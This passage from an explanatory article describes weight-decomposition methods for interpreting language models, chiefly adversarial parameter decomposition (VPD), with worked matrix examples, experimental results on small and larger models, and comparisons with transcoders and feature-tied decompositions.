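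The experiments on particular cases, such as the acronym, were more successful but also less strict. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several ranges of layers, and used the range with the largest effect. They conclude that their descriptions may be "mechanistically accurate at a very coarse level".

Several groups have since re-implemented the method. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, one public library supports small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The library's first release used a separate transcoder for each layer, which avoids the shortcut in the Copenhagen example but makes the graphs longer.

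### Splitting the weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide up the weights of the network itself instead of using a stand-in. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), assumes that a network doesn't use all of its parts on every input, so the unused ones should be removable without affecting the output. These parts need not be individual weights.

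VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix with a read direction v and a write direction u. It takes the inner product of its input with v and outputs u multiplied by the result. Δ is whatever the pieces don't capture, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

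Here is a small matrix that splits into two pieces with no remainder:

```
    W              A               B
[ 3   1 ]  =  [ 2   2 ]  +  [  1  −1 ]
[ 1   3 ]     [ 2   2 ]     [ −1   1 ]
```

A reads along (2, 2) and writes along (1, 1). B reads and writes along (1, −1).

| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Output of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
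| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |

For the input (1, 1), all four weights in W contribute to the output, but only one of the two pieces does, and removing the other, B, would not change the output.

A matrix can be split in endlessly many ways, so VPD trains the pieces to meet four conditions:

- Together they add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible matter on any input.
- The rest are removable in any combination without changing the output.
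- Each piece is as simple as possible.

A second neural network examines the model's activations and gives each piece an importance g, between 0 and 1, at every token. VPD then multiplies each piece by:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the piece stays fully on. If g is 0, then m equals r, so the piece may be on, off or anywhere in between. Training penalises any difference between the altered model's output and the original output, both for random values of r and for values that a search procedure (the "adversarial" part) has adjusted to make that difference as large as possible.

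To see why the search is needed, suppose someone splits W into A, a second copy of A, −A and B, which still add up to W. They could then mark only the first copy of A as important for the input (1, 1) and only the second for (3, 3), as if the network had a separate mechanism for each. Keeping just the marked piece gives the right output for both inputs. But a search for damaging combinations would find that leaving the second copy on for (1, 1) while −A is off gives (8, 8) instead of (4, 4).

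In the extreme case, a decomposition could contain one piece for every training example. It would then amount to a lookup table of the network's outputs, unrelated to how the network works. A test that removed all the unimportant pieces together would not detect this.

But Bushnaq and colleagues don't want the search to succeed by exploiting noise. In a network with superposition, each inactive piece has a small effect. These effects normally almost cancel out, but a search could keep only the ones that push in the same direction. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the search use the same removals on every text in a batch, so it has to find systematic faults.

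The simplicity condition needs its own penalty, because one piece can combine two unrelated jobs. The penalty for a piece that matters at n token positions is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). One piece that matters at 8 positions adds 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25. Two pieces that each matter at 4 positions add about 19 in total, so training favours separating the jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

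### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices (all but the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back) into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

They measured how much worse the model predicted text with some of the pieces weakened or removed, and how much of the original training it would have taken to reach the same level:

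| Pieces in the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The decomposition only partly meets the condition that gives the method its name. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps it was 40. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces severely disrupts the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a faithful decomposition should be, but they expect it could be substantially more robust than this one.

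When the researchers trained each method in its usual way, VPD damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. But VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to reproduce each layer's output. When both methods had the same training objective, VPD's advantage disappeared, although its results depended less on the choice of objective.

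Transcoders and VPD differed more clearly when the researchers varied the number of parts available. Transcoders used nearly all the features they were given, and larger ones split broad features into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues had run into the same problem with Claude. They collected twelve prompts that Claude continued with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. VPD, by contrast, used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether it had half as many available as in the main experiment or four times as many. This suggests that the number of pieces depends on the model and not on what the researchers choose, as it should if the pieces are parts of the model.

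### Attention that spans several heads

An attention head compares numbers from the current position, called a query, with numbers from the position being scored, called a key. VPD splits the weights for both into pieces, so researchers can investigate which pairs of pieces produce a given attention pattern.

In the second layer of the small model, one query piece and one key piece matter at nearly every token, and together they raise attention to recent positions. One head in this layer places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a "previous token head". But removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query pieces made no noticeable difference. The mechanism is spread over several heads, so the usual account of induction heads, which treats whole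 heads as the parts, may divide some models in the wrong places. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly criticise the method of Kamath and colleagues for not identifying units of attention that can span heads.

Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works with two key pieces, one for "it" and one for "there", "here" and "it", so that the model attends back from the verb in phrases like "it is unusual" and "there is a problem". The pieces don't match linguists' categories for these constructions, because they also respond to "it is mine", where "it" refers to a particular thing, and sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

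### A pronoun and a bracket

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve this prediction even when other pieces were removed in damaging ways. The set contained 150 pieces and had two main routes to the output. One starts at "princess" and passes through a piece that is active for female names, among other things. Attention in the last layer then carries the information to the position of "lost". Removing the final piece of this route changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other route starts at the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

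When they dropped the requirement about damaging removals, six pieces were enough. These formed the same two routes and gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when they used a search to choose which of the other pieces to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the set of 150. The six pieces can produce the answer by themselves, but the full model also contains routes to other words, and the six don't explain what suppresses those routes. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the earlier research that looked for small sub-networks by deleting everything else. The 85 sub-networks that Méloux and colleagues found for "exclusive or" came from a search of that kind.

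The graph for "The prince lost" shares 95 of the 150 pieces at the same positions. The six-piece version of this graph produces "his" even when the sentence is about the princess, which suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it. Someone who described the model as working out the character's sex and choosing the matching pronoun would not have expected this asymmetry.

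In the second case, the model predicts the closing bracket ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Information about the opening bracket reaches the "v" through attention in the second layer, where it helps trigger a more specific query in the third layer that matches an opening bracket or similar mark. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pieces that write the third layer's attention output at that position, the probability of ">" fell to 0.02 while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still gave some probability to a closing bracket, but mostly to the wrong kind.

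### Rewriting a piece by hand

If a piece really is a part with a read side and a write side, changing the write side should change what it does but not when it does it. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They replaced its write side with a direction that raises the probability of the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

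They compared the edit with a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights. With only 10 training examples, the trained adjustment disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The researchers also chose a task for which the model had unusually specialised pieces, so the experiment shows that such an edit is possible but not that it is the best way to change a model.

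It is more interesting as evidence about operations, because the researchers changed what one part does with its input and the output changed as they had predicted.

### Larger models

Before VPD, Christensen and Smith used an earlier version of the method that weakened pieces only at random (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). On a toy model trained to do induction, it recovered the expected two-step procedure. They also applied it to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using only two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing one piece for Woods made the model much less likely to name golf as his sport. The model still named Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the piece seems to have helped it get from Woods to golf but not from golf to Woods.

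Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, took the approach to much larger models by tying each piece to a feature in the activations. A sparse encoder, like that of a sparse autoencoder, determines which features are active at a token, and each active feature switches on one piece. The reconstructed output of a weight matrix is:

ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Here x is the input, and g_c is 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise. The features must reconstruct the activations, and the pieces must reproduce the matrix's output. Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder is a special case in which the same direction determines both whether a piece is on and how strongly it responds.

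They tested the method on one weight matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four passages on which a piece was active and one that belonged to a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces tied to features | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
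| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

Cao and colleagues also removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature. In Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. The ratio was 2.5 for the transcoder and 0.9 for VPD. In Gemma-2-2B the transcoder did best.

They trained the VPD versions themselves, one matrix at a time, and VPD's developers might have got better results. But VPD's score remained near chance on the two larger models even when a piece counted as active only above a minimum importance, a change that had greatly improved the score in the developers' own test.

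However, the new method does not require the pieces to add up to the original weights, or the inactive ones to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues left these conditions out because they had mixed or harmful effects on the scores. The scores measure whether a piece is active in similar contexts and whether removing it has a narrow effect. But a decomposition could do well on the first measure without following the network's own steps. The two copies of A, one for the input (1, 1) and one for (3, 3), would reproduce W's output under the new method.

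The removal experiments offer some protection because they take the pieces out of the model's real weights. Subtracting one copy of A from W would change the output for both inputs, showing that the copies weren't separate. A narrow effect in Qwen is therefore evidence that a piece corresponds to something in the model, though weaker evidence than surviving a search for the most damaging combination.

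To decompose a whole model, Cao and colleagues split the 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. They studied sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the model should choose the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had found which heads are involved. Cao and colleagues found pieces in the earlier heads that respond to repeated names, and pieces in a later head that receive this information and help make the model less likely to choose the repeated name. Removing one query piece and one key piece from the later head largely suppressed its usual attention pattern. Some pieces were broader than the task required, such as one that responded to the word after any name, not just the word after "John".

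### Whether the pieces are a vocabulary of operations

A piece of a weight matrix can more reasonably be called an operation than a feature can, because it specifies both an input and an output. But all pieces have the same form, so researchers tell them apart by looking at the text on which each one is active and describing it as a piece for female names, opening brackets or news organisations. These descriptions again rely on ordinary words, and they have the same problems as feature labels.

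Some of the labels are inadequate. The piece for female names is also active in other contexts, particularly scientific ones. Bushnaq and colleagues could not tell what one of the pieces in the bracket example responds to, and their automatic labels did not show that two attention pieces are active mainly at the start of a text. Even with addition, where they could check every pair of numbers, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5. They had confused a step's input with its output, which is easy to do when the only evidence is the text around a feature.

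The descriptions work better for attention. "Raises attention to recent positions" describes what a pair of pieces does, whatever the text is about, and it correctly predicts what happens without the query piece. The same pair appears in the bracket example, where it helps carry information forward from the opening bracket. Of these results, this is the closest to a recurring operation like phosphorylation. But a very small model has about 10,000 pieces, and researchers have described only a few this way. Bushnaq and colleagues can group pieces that tend to matter at the same time, but this produces larger parts, not kinds of operation.

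A list of the pieces also leaves out part of the computation. In the small binary adder, both hidden units receive both inputs with weight 1, so the first weight matrix is a single piece that sends the number of active inputs to both units. The output weights are also a single piece, which subtracts B from A. Without the thresholds, the result would always be zero. All of the logic that makes the network add is in how the thresholds act between the two pieces.

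Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another on a given prompt, but not the function relating them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. Their early results suggest that pieces interact at the nonlinear units in simpler ways than they might have, but they call this evidence far from definitive.

It is also unclear how much of this carries over to large models. The search for damaging removals has been tested mainly on four layers, where the decomposition held up only partly. Cao and colleagues decomposed a single attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B, which is not enough to follow an operation from one layer to the next. The feed-forward part of Llama's layer 18 would be a good place to try, because researchers already have a detailed account of how it adds. Decomposing its weights should produce pieces that match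 the groups of units with periods of 2, 5 and 10. If it did not, either the decomposition or the account of the circles would need revising.
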